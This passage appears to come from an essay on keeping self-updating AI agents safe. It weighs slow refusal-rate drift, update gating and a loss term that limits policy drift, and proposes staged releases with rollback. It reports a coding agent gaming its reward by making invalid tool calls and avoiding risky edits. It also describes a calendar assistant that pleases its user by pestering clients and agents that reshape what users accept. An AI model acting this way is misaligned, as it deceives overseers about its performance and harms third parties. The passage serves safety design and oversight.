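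Slow drift is also easy to miss. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents whose behaviour shifts over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no visible anomaly in any single one. Suppose each update lowers the rate at which an assistant refuses forbidden requests by half a percentage point, and its designers approve any update that lowers the rate by no more than one point from the previous version. Every update passes, but after 20 updates the refusal rate has fallen by ten points.

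An agent that learns from its users can also learn to influence the feedback it receives. Cursor's developers originally discarded any example in which their coding agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was making edits less often and corrected the reward.

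Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want their work done will object, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This argument is plausible when the cheating annoys the person giving feedback, but it fails when the user is content and someone else is harmed, as when the calendar assistant pleases its user by pestering clients. It also fails if the agent gradually changes what the user will accept. Deviation regret would not reveal this change, because it evaluates the agent only in situations the agent's own influence has produced.

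Behdin and colleagues respond to the safety objection by arguing that frozen policies are not a safe alternative, because they degrade as the world changes and cannot follow new safety rules without human intervention. This is a good reason not to leave a policy frozen indefinitely, but it doesn't show that an agent should update itself without approval, since people can also retrain a frozen policy, test it and replace it. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

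Developers can also build some restraint into the training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats alignment as a target that moves, because laws and people's wishes change, and suggests minimising a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi,\pi_{<t}),$$

with an optional further term for stored examples. The first part measures how badly the model meets current preferences, and the second how far it has moved from earlier approved policies. A large λ slows drift, but it also slows the correction of anything that was wrong in those earlier policies.

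For the calendar assistant, staged updates would be a sensible compromise:

1. Freeze the version that users have, and train a copy on their feedback.
2. Test the copy in simulated offices and on a fixed set of forbidden requests. Compare it with the first approved version as well as the latest one, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed.
3. Release it to a few offices. If assistants in different offices compete for the same clients' time, alternate the old and new versions by week, much as Lyft alternated its systems in blocks of several hours.
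4. Watch for changes that the reward doesn't measure, such as clients' complaints or a sudden rise in questions to the user.
5. Keep the last approved version ready to restore.

Cursor runs a set of tests before each release and compares versions on live users. In one comparison, 2.28% more of the agent's edits survived in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But five hours is too short for a test that takes a week to show a problem. Updates to the calendar assistant are less urgent, so it can record the new software's quirks in its notes on Wednesday and keep its current weights until the designers have tested new ones. The notes also need checking because they change what the assistant does. Restoring an old version does not retract invitations that the new one has already sent.
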